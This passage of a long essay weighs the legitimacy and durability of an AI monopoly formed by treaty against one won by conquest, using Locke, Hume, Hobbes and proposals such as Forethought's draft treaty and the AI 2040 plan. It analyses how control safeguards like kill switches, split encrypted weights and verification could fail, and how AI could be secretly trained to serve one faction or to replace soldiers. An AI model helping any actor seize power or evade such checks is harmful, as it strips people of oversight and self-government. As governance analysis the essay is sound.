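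The other eight founders would be in a club led by its strongest member. If they refused to join, they would have little control over AGI and little share in its benefits, and MacAskill says that at worst they would risk total disempowerment. He suggests that they form a group before approaching Washington, which could win them better terms. Leaving would be hard, because Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a party can leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. Otherwise, all the parties must agree to its withdrawal.

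The convention also lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. A founder would struggle to argue that AGI was such a change, because the treaty would be about AGI. A founder that did leave would have one fragment of the encrypted weights, which it could not use without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, and it would have spent years not training frontier models. The founders' consent would therefore be fairly free when they signed and much less free afterwards.

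Countries outside the project would face something close to a choice between joining and losing trade. Only members could buy frontier chips, and a non-member that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade. The harm would depend on how important AI becomes. Losing AI-related trade would hurt if AI is about as important as electricity, and might mean losing nearly all trade if AI does most of the work in the economy.

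Forethought intends the project's promise to respect the sovereignty of countries in good standing to be reassuring. But a country that wanted to keep its own project could hear it as a threat, because states already owe one another that respect and the treaty would make it conditional. The project could avoid this by making the promise to every country and withholding only money and services from those that refused to join. MacAskill might not want that, since a project that had ruled out force against any country would have only trade sanctions to use against a government building something dangerous. He proposes that members decide on enforcement by a two-thirds vote but doesn't say what measures they could vote for.

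If China refused and the coalition's lead grew, the coalition could end up dictating terms to it as a victor would, even if none of the founders had decided to conquer China.

### Dissenting members and their citizens

Even a freely signed treaty raises the question of who has to agree to it. A member that loses a vote has a reason to accept the result because it agreed to the voting rules. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to a club, whose members have a reason to follow its rules whether or not they think a particular rule is good. The strength of that reason depends on how free the choice to join was, so a founder that signed because it feared total disempowerment has less of a duty to accept its defeats than one that could comfortably have stayed out.

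Under the Vienna convention, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it unless the treaty says otherwise. Forethought's draft allows two-thirds of the votes to amend the treaty for everyone. A founder could therefore be bound by terms it voted against, with no clear right to leave. Governments accept similar arrangements in trade and finance, where mistakes are usually reversible, but they might reasonably want a veto or a right to leave when the decisions are about superintelligence.

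How to divide the votes is a separate dispute. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that equal votes are fair only when people have roughly equal stakes. This view implies that a law made by equal votes is illegitimate when the stakes are unequal. Lefkowitz sees an advantage in letting states decide whether to enter an agreement, because those with little at stake can stay out.

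By that reasoning, the United States might deserve more votes on how to spend the project's money, since it would provide most of it. But if AI could disempower or kill everyone, as many supporters of the project fear, an Indonesian has as much at stake in the project's safety decisions as an American. MacAskill's formula is based on investment and doesn't account for danger or need.

Forethought has practical objections to giving each country, or each person, one vote. Under the first system, about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Under the second, a country could seize control after AGI by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Fixed voting weights would prevent that, though Forethought accepts that they could become badly out of proportion over time. These objections do not rule out setting weights by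 each country's population on the day of signing. The objection to that scheme is that Washington would refuse it.

Locke allows people to consent through their representatives, so the elected governments of the nine founders could agree on their citizens' behalf. But an election fought mostly over taxes and health care is weak evidence that voters wanted to merge their country's AI industry into an international project. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that in all international bodies, each step from the voter to the official weakens the voter's influence, until it is merely nominal. Hume saw the same problem in England's revolution of 1688, when a majority of seven hundred people changed the succession to the throne for nearly ten million. He thought most of the ten million accepted the change gladly, though they were given no choice in it.

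A ruler who has never faced a free election has even less legitimacy to pass on. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that systematically violates its citizens' human rights cannot make an institution legitimate by signing on to it, because the government has no legitimacy to transfer. China's signature on an AI treaty would matter enormously for safety, but by this argument it would do little to show that Chinese citizens had agreed. They would still have to live with the result, and nobody has a good way to ask them whether they accept it.

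### Countries that nobody asked

The nine founders have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. Hume observed that in Athens, the most extensive democracy he knew of, fewer than a tenth of the people who had to obey the laws had ever voted on them, if you include women, slaves and foreigners. Intelsat for AGI would begin with about the same proportion, and most of its voters' influence would go through one government.

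MacAskill concedes that the membership is unjust to most of the world, but defends it on the grounds that the realistic alternative is a single nation making all the decisions. That defence rests on results rather than consent, because people in Nigeria or Brazil do not agree to a project merely by being better off under it than under the alternative. It might still be a good argument. Buchanan and Keohane judge an institution partly by whether a better one is feasible, and they reject requiring every state's consent because that would let tyrannies veto valuable institutions. They add that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states acting within an institution than outside one.

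But it matters who makes the fairer version infeasible. MacAskill rules out a broader project largely because the United States would not accept one. The other eight founders can honestly say they took the best deal on offer. The United States cannot justify the unfair treaty by its own refusal of a fairer one, just as a landlord cannot justify a high rent by saying he would not accept less.

Forethought also argues that leaving most countries out is a smaller loss than it seems. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one. Most beings who matter morally, including future people, animals and digital minds, would have no vote under either arrangement. Wider membership might even raise the risk of dictatorship. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64%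 of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

Counting orders of magnitude is a reasonable way to estimate how many moral outlooks a project would take into account, but a poor way to decide who has a right to be asked, because it makes the seven billion people who are left out look like a small remainder. The fact that future people cannot vote doesn't justify ignoring people who can. The survey gives some grounds for keeping power away from authoritarian governments, but not for leaving out India, Brazil and France, which hold competitive elections. The nine founders share intelligence or supply chips, which makes them desirable partners but gives them no special right to decide for others.

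Outsiders could buy a seat on the board, but only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get one. If the project raised the trillion dollars that MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost, a seat would cost more than $10 billion, which is more than many small countries produce in a year.

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, countries that stayed out would have no obligations under the project's treaty unless they expressly accepted them in writing. The members could stop trading with a country that trained large models, but they could not accuse it of breaking a treaty it had never signed. Locke gives the outsiders a stronger defence, because he argued that a conqueror gains no right over people who have done him no injury. The members' consent to rule themselves would therefore not give them a right to rule anyone else. Hume noted that the Achaeans,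 whom he called the freest democracy of the ancient world, still ignored that principle and forced some cities to join their league.

A project could do a lot for outsiders without giving every country a vote. Under the draft treaty, the members decide whether an outside country is still in good standing, and they might profit from deciding that it isn't. An independent tribunal could make that judgement instead. Outsiders could also help negotiate the permanent arrangement that is to replace the treaty. Buchanan and Keohane warn that an institution can be highly accountable to the wrong people, and cite the World Bank, which has traditionally answered to its biggest donors. Intelsat for AGI could easily have the same problem, because its votes follow investment.

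### Time and good government

If nearly everyone comes to live well under an AI monopoly, it may seem pedantic to keep asking how it began. Hume thought so about governments in general. He argued that almost all of them began with conquest or usurpation and without any fair consent, so Locke's standard of consent would condemn nearly every government on record. Hume called consent "surely the best and most sacred" foundation a government could have, but he thought it so rare that there must be some other reason to obey.

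Hume argues that we must obey government because society could not survive without it. Those who say we must obey because we promised still have to explain why we must keep promises. The only good answer is that society could not survive if people broke them. The same answer explains directly why we must obey, so the promise adds nothing. This is as much a problem for Hobbes as for Locke, because both trace the duty to obey back to an act of consent.

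People usually dislike a new conqueror and obey him out of fear, but over the years they come to see his family as their lawful rulers. Hume points out that they consent because they believe the ruler already has a right to rule, so their consent can hardly be what gave him that right.

Hume's argument that people must obey government because society could not survive without it does not extend easily to an AI monopoly, since existing governments already keep order. It would support the monopoly's authority only if uncontrolled AI threatened society as badly as the absence of government does. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone may believe that it does. For them, Hume's argument is a stronger defence of a monopoly won by conquest than Hobbes's, because it does not depend on promises extracted from the defeated. If the danger is only moderate, Hume's argument creates no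 duty to obey the monopoly, however long it lasts.

Long rule does not always win consent. Hume notes that the house of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years while its opponents seemed to grow in number every day. He also denies that calm proves consent. If a usurper kept such strict discipline for ten or twelve years that nobody even murmured, that would not show that people who hated him had accepted him. Likewise, a project whose AI could detect every conspiracy would see the same calm whether people hated it or loved it.

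Buchanan and Keohane offer a more demanding version of the idea that good conduct can earn a right to rule, with three standards for global institutions. An institution must not persist in violating the most basic human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. And its conduct must match its own stated rules and goals, a test they think the United Nations failed in its Oil-for-Food programme for Iraq, when more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. The better an institution does on all three, the stronger its claim to rule, and it may fall short on one if the alternatives are bad and it can correct the fault.

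Buchanan and Keohane argue that outsiders must be able to check all this, and to challenge the standards by which others judge an institution. They presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need. This is a problem for an AI monopoly, which has good reason to keep its weights and methods secret. But it could publish the aims it trains into its AI, its safety tests and the reasons for its decisions, and let independent inspectors see the rest.

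A monopoly gained by conquest could do well on these standards by respecting human rights, sharing medicines generously and strictly following its own rules. But a conqueror wins the comparison with alternatives too easily, because it has destroyed them. Locke said that conquest is as far from setting up a government as knocking down a house is from building a new one. A fair comparison would include what the defeated countries could build if the project let them.

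Buchanan and Keohane were also writing about much milder institutions, such as the World Trade Organization, which depend on the consent of states and do not claim a monopoly of force. They say an institution normally needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, and suggest that members might reaffirm its treaties from time to time. They also say that a right to use coercion to keep everyone else out of an institution's field belongs to a strong conception of legitimacy, which philosophers usually apply to states and which is too strong for global institutions. An AI monopoly would claim that right, so it should probably have to meet a higher standard than theirs. Good conduct alone does not meet even their standard, except perhaps in an emergency.

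### A referendum held by the victor

A victor might seek consent afterwards. Suppose a project disabled all its rivals, ran the world's only frontier AI for five years and then asked the people of the defeated countries to vote on whether it should continue, and 80% said yes.

Hume gives a reason to distrust a vote held in the defeated countries after a conquest. He compares people who live under a government they cannot leave to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, since his only alternative is to jump into the ocean and drown. A vote taken at sea would not show consent either. The defeated countries would be in a similar position, because they would have lost their data centres and perhaps their best engineers, and their hospitals and power grids might run on the conquering project's AI.

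Locke's conditions for consent are a starting point for working out how the vote could be free. He says that people ruled by a conqueror's descendants cannot have consented until they are in "a full state of liberty to chuse their government and governors". At the least, they must have laws to which they or their representatives have freely agreed, and property that nobody can take without their consent. A yes-or-no vote on keeping the project fails the first, stronger condition because voters cannot choose who runs the project.

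For a no vote to matter, the project would also have to commit beforehand to returning the weights or letting the defeated countries train their own models, and someone outside the project would need the power to enforce that commitment. Giving independent officials control of the shutdown switches might be enough. Without some arrangement like this, voters would have only the victor's word that it would honor the result.

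The voters would need a fair chance to make up their minds together. Hume describes how usurpers stay in power by concealing how few supporters they have, giving people no time to assemble, and keeping them ignorant of one another's wishes, so that even those who want the ruler to fall are afraid to say so. An AI monopoly could do all of this more thoroughly than any usurper, and a superintelligence skilled at persuasion could win it a referendum without falsifying any ballots. The opposition would need equal access to the AI, communications that the project could not read, and plenty of time. Even then, it would be hard to show that the project had not shaped opinion during the previous five years.

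The result also depends on who votes. If the victor's citizens took part, they could outvote the defeated population, so each defeated country's votes would have to be counted separately. The electorate would have to be fixed in advance to stop anyone from adding digital citizens. And since Locke held that parents cannot sign away their children's freedom, one vote could not settle the matter forever.

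Many voters might still vote yes because they feared going back to several competing projects. That fear need not invalidate their consent, as long as the danger is real and the winning project did not create it. If the project threatened to cut off medicines after a no vote, it would be adding a danger of its own. It is less clear whether the same is true if it merely stopped supplying medicines that nobody else had the AI to make. The fairest baseline for judging this is probably what the voters would have had if the project had never disabled their AI, but after five years nobody would know what that was.

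A fair vote in favor would not validate a treaty that the project had forced on those governments. Under the Vienna convention, the treaty would have been void from the start regardless of later acceptance, so the governments would need to negotiate a new one. The voters would not have to approve of the conquest, just as Hobbes's subjects did not. But after the vote, the monopoly would depend on their agreement and last only as long as they kept renewing it. A project willing to accept those terms might have done better to offer them before it disabled anyone.

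## Which monopoly is harder to break up or seize

Even a legitimate AI monopoly could collapse. If rivals formed it by agreement, one of them might later see a chance to take everything for itself. A conqueror has no partners who could do that, but it has to survive its rivals' efforts to stop it and then keep control of the people who helped it win.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

The main threat to an agreed monopoly is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit every side fails because the others cannot trust one side to keep it once that side grows stronger. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used this idea to help explain why governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. Robert Powell later argued that large, rapid shifts in power are often the cause. The problem can arise without anyone lying, because a government that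 means to share power can later change its mind or lose an election to someone who never liked the deal.

A simple inequality shows when a member would stay loyal. Let V be the value of everything the project controls, s the member's share of it, p the member's chance of seizing the whole, and c the cost of trying. If a failed attempt leaves the member with nothing, it does at least as well by staying when

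sV ≥ pV − c.

In a made-up example, V is 100, c is 10, and the member's share is 0.52, the same as the American share in Forethought's draft treaty.

| Chance of seizing the whole (p) | Value of trying (100p − 10) | Value of staying | What the member does | Lowest cost that would keep it loyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 52 | Stays | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 52 | Stays | 8 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 52 | Seizes | 18 |
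| 0.9 | 80 | 52 | Seizes | 38 |

The member is tempted once p exceeds 0.62, its share plus the cost as a fraction of the prize (0.52 + 10/100).

An intelligence explosion could push p past that point quickly. Suppose p is 0.5 today, and everyone expects it to be 0.7 in a year because the strongest member controls AI that is improving itself. If the other members broke up the project by force today, they would have an even chance of winning and could expect 40 after subtracting losses of 10 from the fight. The treaty promises them 48, so they would rather keep it if they could count on it. But next year the strongest member will do better by seizing control, and the others will then have a 30% chance of winning and can expect 20 after the same losses. They therefore have a reason to fight now. The strongest member would also prefer the treaty to a fight today, because it would get 52 instead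 of 40. It would promise not to seize control next year, but by then it would do better by breaking that promise.

The other members could offer the strongest one a larger share. With p at 0.7, a share of 60 would satisfy it and leave them 40, as much as they could expect from fighting today. But nothing would stop the strongest member from demanding more than 60. It could ask for 80, since the others would expect only 20 if they refused. Members could handle a slow change in power by adjusting the shares a little at a time. A rise in p from 0.5 to 0.9 in a few months would be much harder to handle.

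An intelligence explosion would also make the prize bigger. If V grew to 1,000 and the cost of seizing it stayed at 10, the member would be tempted to try once p was above 0.53.

This model assumes that having twice as much is twice as good, which may be wrong. Astral Codex Ten argues that transformative AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. A government that mainly wanted its citizens to be healthy and rich would have little reason to risk a 52% share of that surplus for a chance at all of it.

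But governments also care about their power relative to one another, and economic growth doesn't give everyone more of that. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. He points out that two countries can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who keeps the lead and who inspects military sites. Washington might reject terms that let China catch up, while Beijing would see terms that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. If he is right, the share needed to keep one side in the deal may be more than the other is willing to give up.

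### Data centres, kill switches and split weights

Forethought proposes three safeguards for its international project. Two of them, kill switches and encrypted weights held in pieces, are meant to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI. They work by lowering p or raising c in the inequality.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so the American government would get only half of the machines if it sent soldiers into every data centre on its soil. Half might be enough, because the project would pay for training runs three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and half of its capacity could support a run 1.5 or 5 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The other eight founders could match this only by acting together. The United States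 would probably also have most of the expertise, since two of the three developers that Forethought mentions as possible contractors are American and the third, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

The draft treaty doesn't specify how the founders should divide the foreign half, so one country could host all of it and would then be in a good position to hold up the whole project.

The kill switches deal with a takeover more directly. If the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, an American president who seized them would have to find and disable every switch first, or the data centres might stop working. But a switch only stops the machines it is connected to, so if the United States had already copied the weights to other computers, it could carry on there.

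Forethought doesn't specify whether one leader could use the switches alone or several would have to agree. If one could, a takeover would be very hard, but any of nine people could also shut down the project by mistake or to extort something. If each had a 2% chance per year of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do it within five years would be about 60%. The 2% is invented, and a short shutdown might be only a nuisance. Requiring several leaders to agree would make misuse less likely, but the United States might finish a takeover before they agreed to stop it.

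A leader could also use a switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, describes a scenario in which China, which depends less on AI chips than the United States, cripples both countries' computing to gain an advantage. Similarly, a founder of Forethought's project that relied little on the project's AI could threaten to shut it down during a trade dispute, since a shutdown would hurt its partners more than it would hurt the founder.

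Splitting the encrypted weights protects against theft. Two-thirds of the founders, six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt a model. A thief who broke into one country's storage would get a useless fragment, and a government that captured the data centres would still need five partners. Because the rule counts countries, not equity, the United States could not unlock a model alone and could not stop six other founders from doing so, which American negotiators might find hard to accept.

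Forethought proposes splitting a model's weights among the founding governments only if it is technically feasible, and it may not be for a model in use. Chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controls the chips could try to copy the weights. Secure hardware makes copying harder, but it would have to withstand a government with the most capable AI in the world. Splitting the weights also doesn't split the knowledge of how to train a model. A government that had kept its researchers and half of the chips could train another one, though that would take time, which the other founders could use to respond.

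None of these safeguards would catch a developer who secretly trained the AI to serve one country. The founders could all follow the rules, run the model together, and still help one of them take over. Forethought's draft treaty would have the founders set limits on the AI's aims to prevent this, but they would also need a way to detect it. The AI Futures Project proposes publishing nearly everything about how companies train AI. A monopoly that wanted to protect its lead couldn't do that, but it could let inspectors from every member country see the training.

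The safeguards would also have to get stronger as the AI did. In the worked example, a cost of 18 is enough to keep the strongest member loyal when p is 0.7, but it takes 38 when p is 0.9. However, *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, suggests that powerful AI could itself enforce agreements, though it would be weak at this when the deal began. Later in the scenario, reliable lie detection makes agreements much more stable, because a leader who wants to cheat has to explain why he won't take the test. This works if every member can use the lie detector and trusts its results. If only the strongest member has one, that member can use it to find out who is plotting against them.

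### Secret projects and deadlock

A founder could also stay in the project and train its own AI in secret. The eight smaller founders would each have about 2% of the equity, so they have much less to lose than the United States. With the same invented prize and cost, a member with a 2% share would be tempted once p was above 0.12. Its real chance would probably be far smaller. But the inequality assumes that a member gives up its share when it tries to seize the prize, and a secret cheat keeps its share until somebody catches it. The temptation to cheat therefore depends a lot on how likely the others are to detect it.

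*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could probably check AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install special hardware in the data centres and build a jointly verified facility that could run checks without exposing private data. Detailed checks on AI in mobile devices such as weapons would be much harder to agree on politically. A project might therefore be able to enforce a ban on outside training runs long before it could tell whether a member had put its AI into a weapon.

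Verification is unlikely to be too expensive. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, report that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that later hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Getting governments to let foreign inspectors in would be the difficult part.

The forecasters think a covert project has less than a 10% chance of winning in their scenario, and conclude that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader objected in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that China could gain even from a covert project that failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States in the meantime. That is a good reason to expect cheating, but it doesn't show that the deal would collapse, because a country that benefits mainly from slowing its rival has a strong reason to keep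 the deal in place.

Even if nobody cheats, the members may be unable to agree. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it describes in detail how to destroy computing power but includes almost nothing for settling disputes before that. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. The critic doubts that either government would sign a deal in which a failed phone call could lead to the destruction of its most valuable industry.

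One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure, but thought that muddling through with full transparency would be better than the status quo. He may be right about that, but a government deciding whether to sign would still want to know what happens when the presidents can't agree.

Major decisions in Forethought's project could deadlock despite its voting rules, which would make a takeover more tempting. If deadlock halved the project's value to its members, the American share in the worked example would be worth only 26, and the United States would be tempted once p was above 0.36. A conqueror would not need to win votes, so it would be much less likely to deadlock.

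### How the AI 2040 deal is likely to end

The AI Futures Project designed its deal to be temporary. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, explains that the plan has to achieve its aims within a decade or two because the agreement would probably fall apart if the two countries waited fifty years.

Politics can break up a monopoly held by agreement. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them, New START, in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* notes that Russia suspended New START because it no longer wanted American inspectors to visit its facilities. The treaty expired in February 2026, and talks on a replacement had not begun. An AI treaty that relied on inspectors would have the same weakness, since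 either side could refuse to let them in.

Hidden chips also put a deadline on the treaty, because a covert project could use them to win in a decade or more. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and then almost anyone could hide one. Astral Codex Ten says that stopping this completely might take authoritarian-seeming measures or a general economic slowdown.

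As training became cheaper, any AI monopolist would have to watch more and more people, however the monopoly came about. The members of an agreed monopoly could leave much of this work to their own inspectors and police, who know their countries and have some legitimacy there. A conqueror would have to do it in places where people hated it, or rely on local officials who obeyed only out of fear.

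If a deal collapsed, the world could be in more danger than before it began. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that computing power would have kept growing during the deal, so governments might restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much of it, and progress would be even faster than before. This is why the AI Futures Project includes mutually assured compute destruction, under which countries would lose the data centres they built after the deal if it broke down. That removes much of what a country could gain by cheating and returns everyone roughly to where they started.

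If the project set up by Forethought's treaty broke up after five years, the United States would still have the data centres on its territory, which might be the largest in the world by then. The other founders could switch them off for as long as their switches worked, but the treaty wouldn't require anyone to destroy them. The collapse of a monopoly by agreement could therefore easily lead to a monopoly by conquest.

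People can also fail to act on good information. According to an essay published by Algorism, which promotes a code of conduct for people and AI, most of the failures that the forecasters imagine in an appendix are of this kind. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve AI systems because they want the systems to be safe, and a leader decides it is time to race ahead and dares the world to stop him. The essay's author drafted it with AI systems but reports checking its claims against the original. In an agreed monopoly, each member might hope that another would use the switch first, because whoever used it would be blamed for the damage.

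### Hobbes on divided power

Hobbes would object to the safeguards themselves. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, he argues that a ruler's powers are useful only together. A ruler who gives up the army can still judge disputes, but he can't enforce his judgments. Hobbes blamed the English civil war on the widespread belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared power. In chapter 29, he says that dividing a commonwealth's power amounts to dissolving the commonwealth, because the divided powers will destroy one another.

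In the same chapter, Hobbes warns rulers against accepting too little power at the start, because taking the powers they need later looks unjust and makes people ready to rebel. An AI project could make this mistake by starting with control over only very large training runs, then finding ten years later that it needed to control much smaller ones. Members who had happily accepted the original limit might see the new one as a power grab, even if the treaty allowed it.

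By this reasoning, a project whose members keep their own kill switches is a league, like an alliance between kings, not a commonwealth. In a serious dispute, the board's votes would matter only until a member used its switch. Hobbes thought leagues between states were lawful and useful while they lasted, but he didn't expect them to last.

The best reply to Hobbes's objection is his own claim that covenants without the sword are only words. The founders' switches give them a way to enforce their agreement. In the worked example, the weaker members break up the project early because nothing will make the strongest member keep its promise next year. If their switches raised the cost of a takeover from 10 to 18, the strongest member would keep its promise, and the power that Hobbes thought would cause a war would instead remove the weaker members' reason to act early.

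Hobbes's own solution, a sovereign who controlled everything, wouldn't solve the commitment problem, because the members would have to trust the sovereign completely and forever. That might be worth it for individuals who would otherwise live in a war of all against all, but governments have less to escape from and more to lose. So the reply seems stronger than the objection as long as the switches work. If one member found a way to disable them, the arrangement would become the league Hobbes described, with one ally much stronger than the rest.

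Plan A would eventually create something closer to what Hobbes wanted, a common power that no member controls. Around 2040, once researchers were very confident that the AIs were safe, governments would give them control of what Astral Codex Ten calls the sovereignty layer, which includes nuclear weapons. People would still make policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. This would solve the problem of who controls the weapons only if every government trusted the AI with them, and the forecasters want about ten years of research before anyone tries it.

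### Sabotage before the lead is secure

A project that sets out to win alone avoids this bargaining. But its rivals would have a motive to strike first, as Katzke and Futerman describe, and it has nothing to offer them in return for holding back. They could launch cyberattacks, sabotage data centres or wage conventional war, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a summary of the AI Futures Project's scenario.

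The inequality applies here too, with s at zero for a rival that expects to get nothing if the leader wins. Suppose the rival values stopping the leader at 100 and would lose 10 by attacking. It would gain from an attack with more than a 10% chance of success. If the leader had nuclear weapons and might retaliate, the loss could be more like 90, and the rival would attack only if its chance of success was above about 90%. So quiet sabotage seems more likely than missiles, because the rival would lose less and the victim may not know whom to blame.

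A rival might have prepared the sabotage years earlier. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project using parts from existing supply chains would risk installing Chinese trojan horses in its data centres. Factories in Taiwan make and package most AI chips, and moving that production to the United States would take years. The leader could therefore choose between starting quickly with machines it couldn't fully trust and waiting while its rivals caught up.

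Countries may hold back from trying to dominate AI if they expect rivals to sabotage any project that gets close. This idea has been called mutual assured AI malfunction since March 2025. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would have to tell one another in advance how they would respond to each provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. If this worked, no country would gain a monopoly by conquest, and several rivals would remain, each able to damage the others.

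Deterrence might not work, because the danger is hard to see. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan draws a comparison with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar stations can detect a missile launch. With AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. A rival could wait too long for them to agree, or attack a project that was no threat.

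The same critic doubts that China would think it was about to lose. American AI models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots, drones and many other technologies. If Chinese leaders wrongly felt secure because of this, an American project might get through the dangerous period without a fight. But if they were right, the project would have much more trouble turning its lead into control, because a country with that much industry can replace a lot of data centres.

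### Resistance, succession and quarrels among the winners

If the conquest succeeds, the leader's rivals will still have engineers who know how to build AI, and some of them will probably try again. Resistance would be most dangerous to the winner in the first months, while it was still finding hidden chips and copied weights. After that, its advantage would grow, since its AI could improve while everyone else's did not. Resistance might then be hopeless unless someone inside the project helped.

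A monopoly won by conquest is most exposed to its own insiders. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies managed to make their AIs obedient, a tiny group of people, or even one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The members of such a group would have the same commitment problem as the members of a treaty, but without the safeguards. Suppose two of them agreed to share control equally. With the same invented prize and cost, either would be tempted to get rid of the other if they thought their chance of winning, p, was above 0.6. Both could believe this, though at most one could be right. Hobbes's remark that allies fall out after they lose their common enemy applies to them as much as to governments.

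A group that seized a monopoly might prevent a split by training the AI to obey only their joint decisions, which would be a small treaty between the winners. If one person controlled the AI from the start, there would be nobody to split with, so this would probably be the most stable form of conquered monopoly while that person lived.

Hobbes thought the death of a ruler was the great weakness of monarchy. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan* he says that every commonwealth needs an artificial eternity of life, meaning a rule about who governs next. Without one, people ruled by a monarch return to war as soon as he dies. Assemblies troubled him less because they can replace a member who dies. A joint board would have the same advantage, but its members would change in other ways. For example, a new American president might dislike the treaty his predecessor signed.

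AI could make succession much less of a weakness in one-man rule. The ruler could tell the AI whom to obey after his death, and a rival heir would have no army to win over. He might also live much longer if AI found treatments for ageing. The remaining danger is an unclear instruction. If the ruler had named two successors in different years, or his chosen heir had died, the AI itself might have to decide who should rule. Each claimant would try to persuade it, and anyone able to retrain it could determine its answer.

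### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

Even brutal rulers have always needed people to fight for them, collect their taxes and run their offices. Hume observed that a despot might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards as men, by their opinion. A ruler falls when his guards refuse to shoot. Hobbes assumed a similar dependence when he argued in chapter 19 of *Leviathan* that no king can be rich, glorious or safe if his subjects are poor, contemptible or too weak to fight.

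If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler wouldn't need the support of human guards. If it also ran the economy, he could be rich and safe even if his subjects were poor. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo contrasts nuclear weapons, which a president could hardly use to become a dictator at home, with superintelligence, which would be effective at everything, including internal power struggles. With such AI, a monopoly won by conquest would probably be harder to overthrow than any government in history.

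A monopoly won by conquest would be harder to break up than an agreed one, but an agreed monopoly would be hard to break up too. In the worked example, the probability of a seizure, p, depends partly on how many people would refuse to take part. American soldiers might not want to storm a data centre full of Dutch and Japanese engineers, and American engineers might not want to help them. If the project's AI could replace both the soldiers and the engineers, one of the strongest practical obstacles to a seizure would disappear, and p would rise even if the treaty and the voting shares stayed the same.

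Members could slow this down by agreeing not to use the project's AI in their armies and police forces, or by keeping people in the jobs where a refusal would matter most. But verification is politically hardest for weapons, so members would have to trust one another to follow such a rule where they had most reason for doubt.

A ruler without soldiers would still depend on people to keep the power stations running, repair the data centres and make new chips, and Taiwanese or Dutch workers could refuse. Once robots could do those jobs too, the ruler would depend mainly on the AI. Kokotajlo thinks that, under current conditions, our AIs would more likely than not turn on us, and a ruler who had replaced everyone else with AI would have nobody left to help him if they did.

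## What civil-war endings and unions of states show

Claims about how long an AI monopoly would last rest on models and guesswork. But rival groups have often come under one government, through either a deal or one side's victory, and political scientists have studied how well each kind of peace held. Civil wars provide the most cases. Unions of states are rarer but look more like a treaty between governments. The satellite organisation Intelsat is the closest thing to an agreed monopoly over a technology.

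### Deals and victories in civil wars

In 1993 the political scientist Harrison Wagner argued that a civil war is less likely to restart if one side wins, because victory breaks up the loser's organisation, while rivals who share a government each keep the ability to go back to fighting. Licklider tested this on 91 wars in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993* (1995) and found that victories broke down less often than settlements, but only in wars over identity, such as ethnicity or religion. In those wars, genocide was also more likely after a victory. Outsiders who wanted to save lives therefore had to weigh the risk that a settlement would collapse against the risk that the winners would massacre the losers.

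The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft notes in *Peace through Security* that Licklider simply cross-tabulated how wars ended against whether they resumed. This confirmed Wagner's pattern but not his explanation for it.

Toft went further in *Ending Civil Wars* (2010), which covers 137 civil wars fought between 1940 and 2007. In each war, the government was one of the sides, at least 1,000 people a year died in battle on average, and the stronger side suffered at least 5% of the casualties, a rule that leaves out massacres. She treated a war as over after five years without violence. She defined a negotiated settlement as an ending in which neither side admits defeat and both accept terms for governing the country. A ceasefire or stalemate stops the fighting without settling who governs. In a victory, one side acknowledges defeat and surrenders.

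| How the war ended | Wars | Wars that resumed | Share that resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory by either side | 81 | 10 | 12% |
| Victory by the government | 48 | 8 | 17% |
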